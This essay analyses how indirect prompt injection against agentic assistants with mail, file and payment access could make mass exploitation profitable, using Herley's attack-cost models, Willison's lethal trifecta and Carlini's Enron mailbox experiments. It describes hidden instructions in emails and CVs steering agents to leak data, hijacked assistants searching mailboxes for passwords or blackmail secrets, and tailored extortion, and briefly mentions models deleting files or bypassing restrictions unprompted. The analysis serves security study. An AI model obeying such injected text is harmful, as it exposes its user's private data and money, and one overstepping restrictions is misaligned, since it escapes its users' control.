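# How agentic assistants change the cost of mass exploitation

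## How an assistant can be turned against its user

An AI agent, or assistant, is a system that uses tools such as mail, files, a web browser or a payment method to carry out tasks for its user. To do this, it has to read text written by other people, some of whom may be hostile. If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the agent may follow it, using whatever access its user has granted. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It matters for large-scale crime because it reduces the thief's work. To rob a thousand mailboxes, a thief once had to get into each one and search it for something worth taking, but a hijacked assistant already has access and can do the searching.

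### What assistants can reach in late 2026

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of usage data from OpenAI's Codex tool, distinguishes chatbots, which answer people's questions, from agents, to which people delegate tasks of several steps. An agent uses outside tools, inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents on its own. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection* that a misled system that only writes text produces an embarrassing answer, while one with a logged-in session, a mailbox and a payment method uses them to take actions.

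The large vendors now sell such agents as ordinary office and household products. Microsoft's Copilot draws on a customer's emails, documents, and Teams meetings and chats. On November 17, the company began rolling out Autopilot, its long-running autonomous agents, to customers in its Frontier program (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Google says its equivalent, Gemini Spark, connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets with no setup and keeps working while the user's laptop is closed (*Introducing Gemini Spark*, 2026). Users can also email Spark at its own address, according to The Next Web (*Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague*). In September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and browser and can also operate the user's, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported (*OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结*, 2026).

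Access to mail and files is therefore standard, and browser access is common. The ability to make payments is arriving more slowly. In May 2026, Android Authority reported that Google planned to let Spark make purchases within months, though users would still have to approve high-stakes actions.

It is harder to say how many people use assistants with this sort of access, because the largest published figures count all users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for its products. Google's chief executive said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These totals include people who only ask for things like recipes and whose assistant never reads mail from strangers.

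Two other figures come closer. OpenAI put the weekly users of its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, at more than 35 million in late September, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Many are programmers. In June, when Codex alone had about 5 million weekly users, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put knowledge workers at roughly 20 percent of them. The same share of 35 million would be 7 million people, which is probably too low because the number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast.

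The other figure comes from Microsoft (2026), which told investors in July that it had over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. That is about 6 percent of the 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats that Tony Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, took from the company's October results. A seat is a licence, and some licences go unused. Microsoft published no new user count in October, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports the company's statement that daily Copilot users had grown more than fivefold in a year.

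The two companies' agents probably have tens of millions of users between them, with an unknown overlap, not counting people who use agents from Google and other vendors. The number is changing quickly. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, peaked at about four million paying weekly users, a person with knowledge of the product told The Information. The number could also grow much more. Kim (2026) reports in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* that more than 4 billion people use Gmail, Docs and Google's other Workspace apps, and Spark connects directly to those apps. So far Google has released Spark to paying subscribers, and Rijo notes that it left out the European Union and the United Kingdom when it extended Spark to 160 countries.

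### One stream of text

Each of these products uses a large language model, a program that reads a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The software around the model rebuilds that sequence as the work proceeds. It puts the developer's standing instructions first, then the conversation so far and a description of each tool the model may use. When the model calls a tool, the software appends the result as more text, so an email that the agent opens ends up in the same sequence as the user's request to open it.

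Nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat the request as an instruction and the email only as information. Developers add markers to show which is which, and they train models to respect them. In April 2024, for example, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank a developer's rule above a user's request, and both above text from third parties. Such training makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction. Rijo describes the result as a preference rather than a partition, which seems right, because the learned behavior can fail on text unlike the training examples.

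Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have mostly fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which mark part of the input as data in advance so that the database engine can never run it as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no place for such a barrier, because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions.

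His example is a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. The injection is indirect because the candidate never has access to the recruiter's system and instead leaves the instruction in a document that the system will read.

David C prefers to think of the problem as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks that nobody may ever fully fix the flaw, so organisations should plan for the remaining risk. This is an expert's tentative judgement about how current models work. Only testing can establish how often a given message would trick a given model.

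The security firm Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it that September. In early demonstrations, the attacker typed directly into the model. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could also work remotely, through content that an application retrieves. They coined the term indirect prompt injection and demonstrated the attack on applications they had built for the purpose and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

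### What a thief needs

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) sets out three conditions that together let a stranger's instructions to an agent lead to data theft: the agent has access to private data, it can be exposed to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker controls), and it can send data to the outside world. Security people use the term "exfiltration" for sending private data out to an attacker.

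Suppose a user keeps a note of a gym locker number and asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a request for the locker number. In the worst case, the model treats the request as an instruction every time.

When all three conditions hold, the assistant looks up the note and sends the stranger the locker number. If the assistant opens only messages the user wrote, the request never reaches the model. If it reads the stranger's message but has no access to the notes, it cannot find the number. If it can read both the mail and the notes but cannot send anything, the number appears in the morning summary, which only the user sees, and the user may wonder why it is there.

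In each of these failed thefts, the model's permissions had changed, but it had not become any better at spotting a trick. Willison's scheme is appealing in practice because a company or a user can set the model's permissions but not its judgement.

Useful assistants tend to meet all three conditions at once. Access to a mailbox can be enough, because anyone who knows the address can put text into it, it holds private correspondence, and it can send messages. Willison writes that vendors have promptly fixed almost all of the cases researchers reported to them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who combine tools from different makers don't get this protection, and they have many such routes to block, because any tool that can make a web request can also send data out.

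The conditions also have to hold at the same time. An assistant might read strangers' mail in one task and open the user's files in another, but never do both in the same task. It might need the user's approval to send messages. So the tens of millions of people with agents are an upper limit on how many are exposed to this kind of theft today. The actual number depends on settings that vendors' user counts do not cover. Always-on agents raise that number, since they may read a message without anyone asking them to or watching.

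Willison's conditions describe data theft, but an agent can do other damage when fewer of them are met. An agent that can spend money can cause harm just by reading the wrong text. In StakeBench, a set of tests on web-shopping agents from June 2026 that Rijo describes, injected content could quietly put a competing seller at a disadvantage without sending private data anywhere, while still leaving the shopper with an acceptable recommendation. David C's broader rule of thumb for the possible harm is to imagine the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

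### Hijacking and its neighbours

News about AI and crime often groups together things that have little in common. In some cases, criminals use their own AI systems, for instance to write fraudulent letters or search a company's servers for flaws. The criminal chooses, pays for and directs the model, and the victim need not use any AI. The criminal can do more in a day this way but still has to find a way to gain access.

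An AI model can also do harm without an attacker. It might delete files that nobody asked it to delete, or bypass a restriction to finish a task. The fault then lies in how its developers trained it or set it up, and no outsider planned the harm or stands to profit from it.

A criminal who hijacks a victim's assistant gives it instructions that it carries out using the victim's access. The assistant may be well made and otherwise behave well. The criminal can also use a private AI system to write the hostile message, but evidence about criminals' use of their own AI is poor evidence about hijacking, and vice versa. Statistics on machine-written fraud do not show how often assistants follow strangers' instructions, and neither do tests of whether a model misbehaves unprompted.

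Willison defined "prompt injection" as the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and he complains that the term has drifted from that meaning. Many people take it to mean a user tricking a chatbot into writing something embarrassing. This adds to the confusion, because the user is the victim of indirect prompt injection, not the attacker.

Only hijacking moves the criminal's work onto the victim's own software. The assistant is already logged in and can search years of correspondence, in whatever language the user writes, without the attacker having to read any of it. The attacker does not pay for the computing, and the victim may be billed for some of it. Microsoft added usage-based charges to Cowork, its agent for multi-step tasks, in July 2026. Since December 1, it has by default billed small businesses by use for eligible Copilot services, with an adjustable limit that Millward gives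 as 4,000 credits per user per month.

A hijacked assistant may remove some of the costs that used to limit mass attacks, but others may well remain. Somebody still has to write a message that works, get it in front of assistants, and turn the stolen information into money.

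## The attacker's costs and the idea of an attack that scales

The fixed cost, F, is the time or money it takes to write and test a hostile message and set up the means to send it. The attacker incurs it only once, before the first victim sees the message. The cost per recipient, c, is the added cost of each person the attacker tries to reach. It is a tiny fraction of a cent for a mass email and may be an hour's wages for a con artist on the telephone.

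### Costs that grow with the crowd

Anyone who attacks for money has to take in more than they spend. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting failed attempts, and C is its cost. That cost includes finding suitable victims, breaking in, and turning access into money.

Herley rejects the common assumption that cybercrime costs too little for this condition to matter. His best argument is about spam. If spam cost nothing to send, it would swamp all other traffic, so we should ask why there is so little of it. He also doubts that a script that finds dozens of victims today will find dozens more tomorrow and the day after.

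Herley calls an attack scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then C(2N) is far below 2·C(N). Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on a talk he gave in 2010, gives phishing as a typical example. Once the infrastructure is in place, sending ten million emails takes hardly more time or money than sending five million. The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to N.

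Scalable attacks fill everyone's spam folder, but Herley argues that they are a minority, because an attack doesn't scale if a person has to do any work for each target. A thief who reads passwords over people's shoulders has to stand near each victim. Someone guessing the answer to a security question has to find out where the victim went to school. Some frauds scale only at first. The "Nigerian prince" letter goes out to millions for almost nothing, but then a person has to write back to everyone who answers.

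Two categories may be too few. In *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) study voting systems and other cryptographic protocols, and count how many participants an attacker can affect each time a security assumption fails. Stealing the key of a central authority that vouches for everyone's identity affects every user. In a decentralised network where users vouch for each other, Hetzel et al. estimate that stealing the best-connected user's key directly affects about 2.4 percent of users. Other systems resist completely until the attacker reaches a threshold, and then fail completely. A message that worked on every copy of a popular assistant would be more like stealing the central key.

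### Why personal attention was too expensive

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares two attackers with the same budget. One sends spam, and the other spends an hour on each target, at the US minimum wage. The budget comes from a documented spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in about $2,800. Herley supposes that the spammer just broke even, so the campaign also cost about $2,800. For that amount, the targeted attacker reaches 386 people, and the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

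Her extra care does help. In an experiment Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 72 percent of people, 4.5 times as many as the 16 percent fooled by generic ones. But this gain is small compared with the reach she has given up. The spammer can't easily copy her either. Herley estimates that personalising the emails would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each, which rules out any human work.

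The targeted attacker therefore has to look for people who are worth far more than average and leave everyone else alone. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley offers this as one reason why so many careless people come to no harm, noting that "most users never experience most attacks."

The argument depends on the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim, which has since fallen. Hetzel and colleagues note that Herley's view of personalisation may no longer hold now that attackers can use AI. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue this at length in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. In their simple model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. That upfront cost is large, so the attacker needs many victims and has no time to study any of them. The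 attacker therefore uses the same crude attack on all of them, such as locking their files and demanding a ransom.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let attackers target many people and still tailor the attack to each one. They had models search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Searching the whole collection with the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. One language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95 percent of what it flagged was correct. An older scanning tool cost $1.50 but found about half as many, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct.

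This comes to 40 to 67 cents for each employee's mail, which averages more than 3,000 messages. No one could read that many in Herley's one hour of paid work. However, the attacker in this scenario has already broken into the victim's computer and pays for the model.

### Why most careless people escape

Cheap attacks are often unprofitable too. Florêncio and Herley ask why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They start with a survey in which 20 percent of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, though thieves rob a far smaller share of users.

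The usual rule in security is that a defence is only as good as its weakest link. This makes sense for a determined attacker with one target, who will try every way in. A mass attacker instead picks one method and uses it on a whole crowd. Florêncio and Herley write the expected return as

(1 − Pr{SP}) · Σ Pr{eᵢ}·Gᵢ − C(N)

Here eᵢ is the effort user i puts into defending against this method, Pr{eᵢ} is the chance the user falls for the attack despite that effort, and Gᵢ is what the attacker gains if the user does. Pr{SP} is the chance that the service provider, such as a bank, stops the fraud anyway. The sum runs over all N users attacked, so each person's precautions reduce the total a little. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-efforts defence. If enough people are careful, the method loses money, attackers drop it, and careless users are protected too.

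They give the example of a bank account that holds $100 and has the name of the customer's dog as its password. Suppose that 1 percent of customers use such a password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of those customers, and that it can also discover the bank username for 1 percent of that smaller group. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. A method this easy will also attract rivals. If a hundred attackers use it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each earns an average of a millionth of a dollar per person attacked.

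The attacker would like to target only careless customers, but has no cheap way to identify them. A smaller campaign also costs more per user, because so much of the cost is fixed. Florêncio and Herley observe that someone who can spam 350 million users for $100 can't reach 3.5 million for $1.

It is unclear how well this protection carries over to AI assistants. Users do little of the defending. The vendor trains the model and sets up the filters, so millions of people may have nearly the same defences. Florêncio and Herley write that everyone can get away with being sloppy as long as they are sloppy in different ways, but two people with the same assistant and settings may well have the same weakness. However, a single improvement by the vendor can protect all users, much as a bank's fraud checks protect customers who choose bad passwords.

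### Why attackers keep using old methods

A high fixed cost also makes attackers slow to change their methods. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, reports that for most types of software, the most attacked 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of the attacks on a million internet users.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this as a rational reluctance to work. Their attacker already has an exploit, a working way to use some flaw, and earns money from the machines that still have it. That number falls as owners install patches. Keeping the old exploit going costs almost nothing, while a new one means paying a large fixed cost again. The attacker does best to wait until the old one stops earning enough. In slightly simplified notation, the best time to wait is

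T* = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − (δ/(λ+δ))·M ]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine, M the number of extra machines that the exploit would open up, λ the rate at which owners patch, and δ the attacker's discount rate, a measure of their impatience for money. An expensive exploit lengthens the wait, and a profitable one shortens it. Faster patching lengthens it too, because the new exploit then has less time to earn back its cost. For ordinary discount rates, they expected attackers to wait more than 100 days.

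They tested the model on records that the security firm Symantec gathered from more than a million computers over up to three years. They checked 2.3 million pairs of successive attacks to see whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one. Even among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent used the same exploit. New flaws overtook old ones only after about 800 days. Attackers also rarely used two exploits for the same version of a program. The clear exception was a pair for Internet Explorer, where the second exploit was almost a copy of the first and so took almost no effort to make.

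The pattern fits the model, but Allodi and colleagues concede that it could have other causes, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits. The data also date from 2013 or earlier and come from one company's customers.

Two of the model's quantities may be quite different for AI assistants. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which patches took more than six months to reach 90 percent of vulnerable systems. The vendor of an online assistant can change the language model or its filters for all users at once, so an attack message might stop working much sooner. The cost of a new attack could also fall. Carlini and colleagues found that language models could already find and exploit simple flaws in little-used software. If new attacks are cheaper, attackers have less reason to keep using old ones.

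### The profit formula

For a campaign against AI assistants, these ideas combine into one formula:

expected profit = N·x·p·g − F − c·N

N is the number of recipients. The exposure, x, is the share of recipients whose agent can both access private data and send it out when it reads the message. The takeover rate, p, is the share of those exposed agents that carry out the injected instruction. The number of agents taken over is therefore N × x × p. The gain per takeover, g, is the attacker's average income from a hijacked agent, minus the cost of turning access into money. A bank that blocks stolen payments lowers g.

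A hypothetical attacker with a fixed cost F = $20,000 and a cost per recipient c = $0.0001 would spend $20,100 to reach a million recipients, and only $100 more to reach two million. If each recipient instead needed $20 of human labour, the first million would cost $20 million on top of the fixed cost.

If x and p are both 1 percent, a million recipients produce 100 takeovers, and the automated attacker breaks even when each takeover brings in $201. The table shows how this changes with the size of the campaign.

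| Recipients | Takeovers | Break-even g, automated (c = $0.0001) | Break-even g, with labour (c = $20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | $2,001 | $202,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | $201 | $200,200 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | $21 | $200,020 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | $3 | $200,002 |

Growth helps the automated attacker a great deal, because it spreads the $20,000 over more takeovers. The other attacker gains little, because each hijacked agent must still bring in at least $200,000, which is far more than most people's mail could be worth.

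The assumed cost per recipient, c, is if anything too high. If the spammer in Herley's example broke even, each email cost $0.000008, less than a tenth of c. But a lower c would barely change the break-even gain. In the campaign with a million recipients, halving c lowers that gain by 50 cents, while halving the takeover rate doubles it to $402.

The bottom rows of the table probably make the attacker's results look better than they would be, because they keep x, p and g the same however large the campaign gets. Herley points out that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss. It alerts defenders, who may reduce p, and attracts competitors. *Small World*, a study of attackers who pursue the same victims, shows that several of them together always extract less than one would alone.

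The formula also leaves out people who attack for other reasons. A spy or a vandal may be happy to lose money.

### Five premises

The argument that agents make mass exploitation cheap rests on five premises:

1. One more recipient costs the attacker almost nothing.
2. The hijacked agent does the searching, at the victim's expense.
3. One message takes over a worthwhile share of agents.
4. The takings become money without labour for each victim.
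5. Defenders do not close the route before the attacker has earned back the fixed cost.

Decades of spam have shown that adding one more recipient costs almost nothing. Public posts can be cheaper still. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies AI agents that trade shares based on the news. A single post reaches every agent that reads the feed, so the attacker doesn't have to message each victim. The attacker in the study plants false news rather than hidden instructions, but delivery costs the same either way. An exposed agent may not read the message, though, and x could be very small.

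There is also good evidence that a hijacked agent can do the searching. Assistants already search for their users, and Greshake and co-authors showed that outsiders could direct such systems. This saves the attacker little on computing, since they could search 100 mailboxes with their own model for $40 to $67 at the prices Carlini and colleagues paid. The larger expense is getting into the mailboxes, which a hijacked agent can already access.

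The claim that one message can take over a worthwhile share of agents needs evidence. A demonstration shows only that an attack can succeed against one system on one day. The attacker needs a message that works on many people's agents, with different models and settings. Laboratory success rates that average over many different messages do not measure this directly.

Past experience casts the most doubt on the premise about money. Herley writes that turning access into money "is a lot harder than it looks", partly because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. But the premise is stricter than necessary. In the example with a million recipients, spending $20 of labour on each takeover, rather than on each recipient, would add only $2,000 in all. The attacker would then need $221 from each victim, instead of $201, to cover that labour as well. The attacker can afford some human work at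 the end if the agents have already done the sifting, but may run out of people to do it.

Evidence is also needed on how quickly defenders respond, because a fast response can make the attack lose money even if everything else goes well for the attacker. If the vendor blocks the message after 100,000 of the million recipients have received it, the attacker has spent $20,010 and earned $2,010 from ten takeovers at $201 each. The prompt fixes that Willison described followed reports from researchers. Criminals do not report their attacks, so a vendor first has to notice them, and the time that takes would have to be measured.

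## Finding valuable victims and turning access into money

The gain per takeover, g, is an average over all the agents an attacker hijacks, most of which probably bring in nothing. One mailbox may contain the login for a company's payroll, while the next hundred contain newsletters and delivery notices. The attacker has to find the payroll login and then turn it into money. Both tasks used to take human time, which prevented a lot of crime.

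### Why most targets are not worth attacking

A viable target is a victim from whom the attacker would make a net profit. In 2012, Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, modelled the search for such people. In a population of N users, a share d is viable. Attacking a viable user brings a net gain G, and attacking anyone else loses C, the cost of one attack. An attacker who goes after everybody therefore makes

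N · [d·G − (1 − d)·C]

and this is positive only if

d > C/(G + C)

Suppose G is $100. If each attack costs $20, perhaps for an hour or two of someone's time, one target in six has to be viable for the campaign to break even. If each attack costs two cents, about one in 5,000 is enough. If attacks were free, a single viable person in the population would make the campaign profitable.

Few people are viable victims in this sense. Herley notes that anyone can look up the richest people in the world, but attacking them is not a reliable way to get rich. A thief who steals a bank password but can't make an irreversible transfer also gains nothing for the effort.

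When viable people are too rare for the attacker to go after everyone, the attacker has to choose. Herley supposes that the attacker gives each user a score based on whatever is visible, such as address or place of work, then starts with the most promising and works down the list. The best place to stop is where

dtp/dfp = ((1 − d)/d) · (C/G)

Here tp is the share of all viable users the attacker has attacked so far, and fp is the same share for non-viable users. The left side measures how well the list still separates the two groups. When viable users become rarer, the right side grows, and the attacker has to stop nearer the top of the list.

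As viable users become rarer, the number of victims falls faster than the number of viable users. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker's scores rank a viable user above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time, and a success brings in nine times the cost of an attack. If one user in ten is viable, the attacker earns the most by attacking about 82 percent of the viable users. If one in a hundred is viable, that figure drops to 34 percent, so a tenfold drop in viable users cuts the number of victims 24-fold. The drop gets steeper as viable users get rarer. When a success brings in 100 times the cost of an attack, going from one viable user in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

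Better scores would help the attacker find victims, but producing them requires examples of known viable victims. Herley guesses that a really accurate ranking might take hundreds of these examples, and an attacker who could find that many would have little need for the ranking.

Misjudging potential victims is expensive too. Herley imagines an attacker who overestimates the share of viable users tenfold, the gain fivefold, and their own ability to tell viable users from the rest. That attacker earns almost 7,000 times less than expected. Even a sound plan can fail for lack of cash. If each attack costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60 percent chance of spending it all before finding a victim.

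This explains the odd wording of the "Nigerian prince" letter. Herley found that 51 percent of the scam emails collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 percent named a different West African country. Someone already lying about stolen millions could just as easily claim to be from Switzerland, and most readers now recognize the word "Nigeria" as a sign of fraud.

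Herley argues that the scammer wants most readers to recognize the scam. Most of the work is in writing back to those who reply, perhaps for weeks. A more believable letter would attract more replies, including some from people who would eventually pay, but also many from people who would see through the story before sending any money. The time spent on that second group would make the scam unprofitable. The scammer can't tell in advance who is gullible, but an absurd letter puts off more skeptical readers at the start, so gullible people identify themselves by replying.

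### Searching widely and closely

Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails to test their idea that language models allow attacks to be both broad and tailored. Searching for passwords cost 40 to 67 cents per employee and was the easy part, since a password is a short string that often appears next to the word "password". They estimate that the model is worth its extra cost over a conventional scanner if a password is worth more than 40 cents to the thief. They also warn against reading much into the number of passwords found, because people now email passwords far less often than they did in Enron's day.

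The harder test was to find information that a keyword search couldn't find. Carlini and colleagues sorted the mail into 150 sets, one per employee, and asked a model to describe everyone the employee was writing to. In one set, it found a man who was having an affair with a colleague. No single message revealed the affair, so the model had to compare how he wrote to two women about groceries, lifts to work and secret meetings. Only the strongest model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

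Models also worked well on material that older tools handle poorly. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into other languages, the conventional scanner found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English count. The model's count changed by no more than 6 percent in any language. In scanned files on the Kennedy assassination, many of them typed or handwritten, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, while the conventional tools found 142.

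Under Herley's model, this flexibility could matter more than the extra passwords. Suppose the viable users fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different kind of attack. Each group is so sparse that, in his example, the share of viable users worth attacking falls from 34 percent to about 2 percent. A thief who only knows how to sell card numbers has no use for evidence of an affair. If one AI model can look for anything of value and suggest what to do with it, the 20 sparse groups become more like one large group. Nobody has measured this effect, but it follows fairly directly from Herley's model.

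### What the search costs now

Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of these searches were too expensive to be worthwhile in 2025, but expected cheaper models to change that. Prices have since fallen, but estimates of how fast differ enormously.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled 21,024 posted prices and found that existing models became only about 7 percent cheaper per token each year between January 2025 and July 2026. Adjusted for capability, prices fell about 40 percent a year, because developers kept releasing better models at similar prices. This decline had stopped by 2026, however, and Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen.

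In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated that capability-adjusted prices fell by about 70 percent a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. Epoch's method, as Zhu describes it, tracks the cost of completing tasks across different models and settings. This measure is probably the most relevant to a thief, who wants a fixed result, such as the passwords in a mailbox, and doesn't care which model produces it.

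Over a year and a half, the cost of the password search would fall to between 19 and 31 cents per mailbox at Zhu's rate, between 7 and 11 cents at the rate from Zhang and colleagues, and about one cent at Epoch's.

Buyers are also paying less per token. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the spending platform Ramp showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March, while frontier models' share of their usage fell.

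But a thief who moved to a newer model could pay more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two cheap models in the Enron test, at 10 cents per million input tokens in February 2025. In May 2026, Google charged 25 cents for what it called its most cost-efficient model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, or half that for batch jobs.

### When the victim pays for the search

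In all these searches, the attacker pays for the model. A hijacked assistant runs on its user's account, so the user or the vendor pays instead. The table applies Herley's condition to the cost of the search, assuming a gain of $100 from each viable mailbox. It leaves out the cost of gaining access and collecting the money.

| Who searches, and for what | Attacker's cost per mailbox | Share of mailboxes that must be viable |
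|---|---|---|
| Conventional scanner, passwords | $0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cheap model, passwords (2025 prices) | $0.40 to $0.67 | 1 in 250 to 1 in 150 |
| Strong model, compromising secrets (if the whole search cost $3,000) | $20 | 1 in 6 |
| The victim's own assistant | about $0 | any share |

If an attacker only wants passwords, using the victim's assistant saves very little, because a cost of 67 cents, or one cent, would rarely decide whether a campaign makes money. It saves much more when the attacker is searching for secrets. At $20 a mailbox, with one useful discovery among 150 employees, the attacker would spend $3,000 to find one person to blackmail. If the victims' assistants do the reading, the attacker spends nothing on the 149 mailboxes that contain no such secret. The argument that agents change the economics of crime is therefore strongest for expensive, careful searches that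 used to require a human reader.

A hijacked assistant may search less thoroughly, though. Carlini and colleagues gave the model each employee's mail in bulk, whereas assistants commonly use a mailbox's search function and read only the messages it returns. That works well for finding a password but could easily miss evidence of an affair.

Usage limits restrict the search further. Microsoft's default of 4,000 Copilot credits a month for each small-business user limits how much a thief could do in one account, but each additional victim comes with a separate allowance. Thieves who use their own account have only one allowance. Google, for example, starts developers on free access with limited models, then moves them to prepaid billing. A provider that notices the misuse can also close the account.

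An attacker who searches a victim's data through the victim's own assistant leaves records in the user's history and on the vendor's servers. A thief who has copied a mailbox can search the copy in private, although making the copy may leave traces. If thousands of assistants ran the same strange search after opening the same message, the vendor would have a good chance of noticing, and a user might spot an unfamiliar task or an unexpected charge. There is little public evidence on how often any of this happens. For the attacker, the risk of discovery may well outweigh the savings from not paying for the computing.

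Failed searches do the attacker little harm as long as they waste only the assistant's time. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about errors in general. If 10 percent of a thief's attempts fail because of model hallucinations, the thief loses about 10 percent of the takings, whereas a hospital or a bank could not accept such an error rate.

This works less well when valuable things are rare. In another of their experiments, a model searched a million web images for sensitive financial documents. It flagged 210, of which 12 were real. Most of the others were stock photographs and pictures of mock credit cards. At their estimate of a cent per image, the search cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each real document.

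An attacker who hijacked an assistant would avoid the $10,000 cost but would still have to deal with the false alarms. Suppose somebody spends $20 of working time on each item the model flags. If 95 percent of the items are real, as with the Enron passwords, the false ones add about a dollar to the cost of each real one. If 12 in 210 are real, they add $330.

Herley has suggested that defenders exploit this weakness by creating decoys, such as bank accounts set up only to waste criminals' effort. When a hijacked assistant does the searching, decoys take none of the attacker's effort at that stage, but they still waste the time of whoever tries to turn the access into money.

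An assistant also has access to facts that Herley's attacker has to guess, such as where the user banks, who employs them and how much they owe. These facts should make the scores far more accurate. But a user's emails are weak evidence of whether they would pay a blackmailer or go to the police.

### Why access is not money

The main objection to this argument is that a thief with complete access to someone's digital life may still be unable to make money from it. Herley goes through what an ordinary user has to steal and finds most of it worth little to a thief.

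Bank passwords are the most valuable data to steal, but banks reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Mules often don't know they are part of a fraud, and each can handle only one or two transfers before payments start to bounce. Recruiting mules limits the business far more than stealing passwords does. Herley cites anecdotal reports that stolen logins sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

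Herley considers most other passwords worthless. A thief can use an email account to reset a bank password, but then still has to get money out of the bank account. Social media accounts are useful mainly for pretending to be a stranded traveller and asking the victim's friends for money, which takes a lot of work. After hackers wiped the journalist Matt Honan's devices and took over his Twitter account, he felt lucky that they hadn't used his email to get into his online banking. Herley thinks the attempt would almost certainly have failed.

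Access to a whole computer is not worth much more. Criminals paid about $100 to $180 to install their software on a thousand machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Herley puts the revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year, and cites an estimate of $97 million for fake antivirus software.

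A hijacked agent would have to be worth far more than a compromised computer for the attacker to break even. In the earlier example with a million recipients, each takeover had to bring in $201, more than a thousand times the price of a compromised computer. Even with 100 million recipients, each had to bring in $3, at least 16 times that price. If criminals could do no more with an agent than they did with a computer in 2010, the campaign would lose money at every size in that table.

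These figures are about 15 years old, and the market has changed since. They also describe what criminals paid for a machine before anyone had looked at what was on it. Carlini and colleagues argue that the contents are worth more than the machine, but that nobody could afford to look through them. The objection is strong, but it applies mainly to crude uses of access. Answering it requires showing that tailored uses bring in more.

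### Extortion that fits the victim

The most promising use of private data is to threaten its owner with publication. Ordinary ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, so someone with good backups can refuse, but backups don't help against a threat to publish the files. Many ransomware gangs already make both threats. Carlini and colleagues write that these gangs choose what to release by simple methods, and often threaten to publish gigabytes of files that may or may not be sensitive. A model could pick out the few documents that the victim would pay most to keep private.

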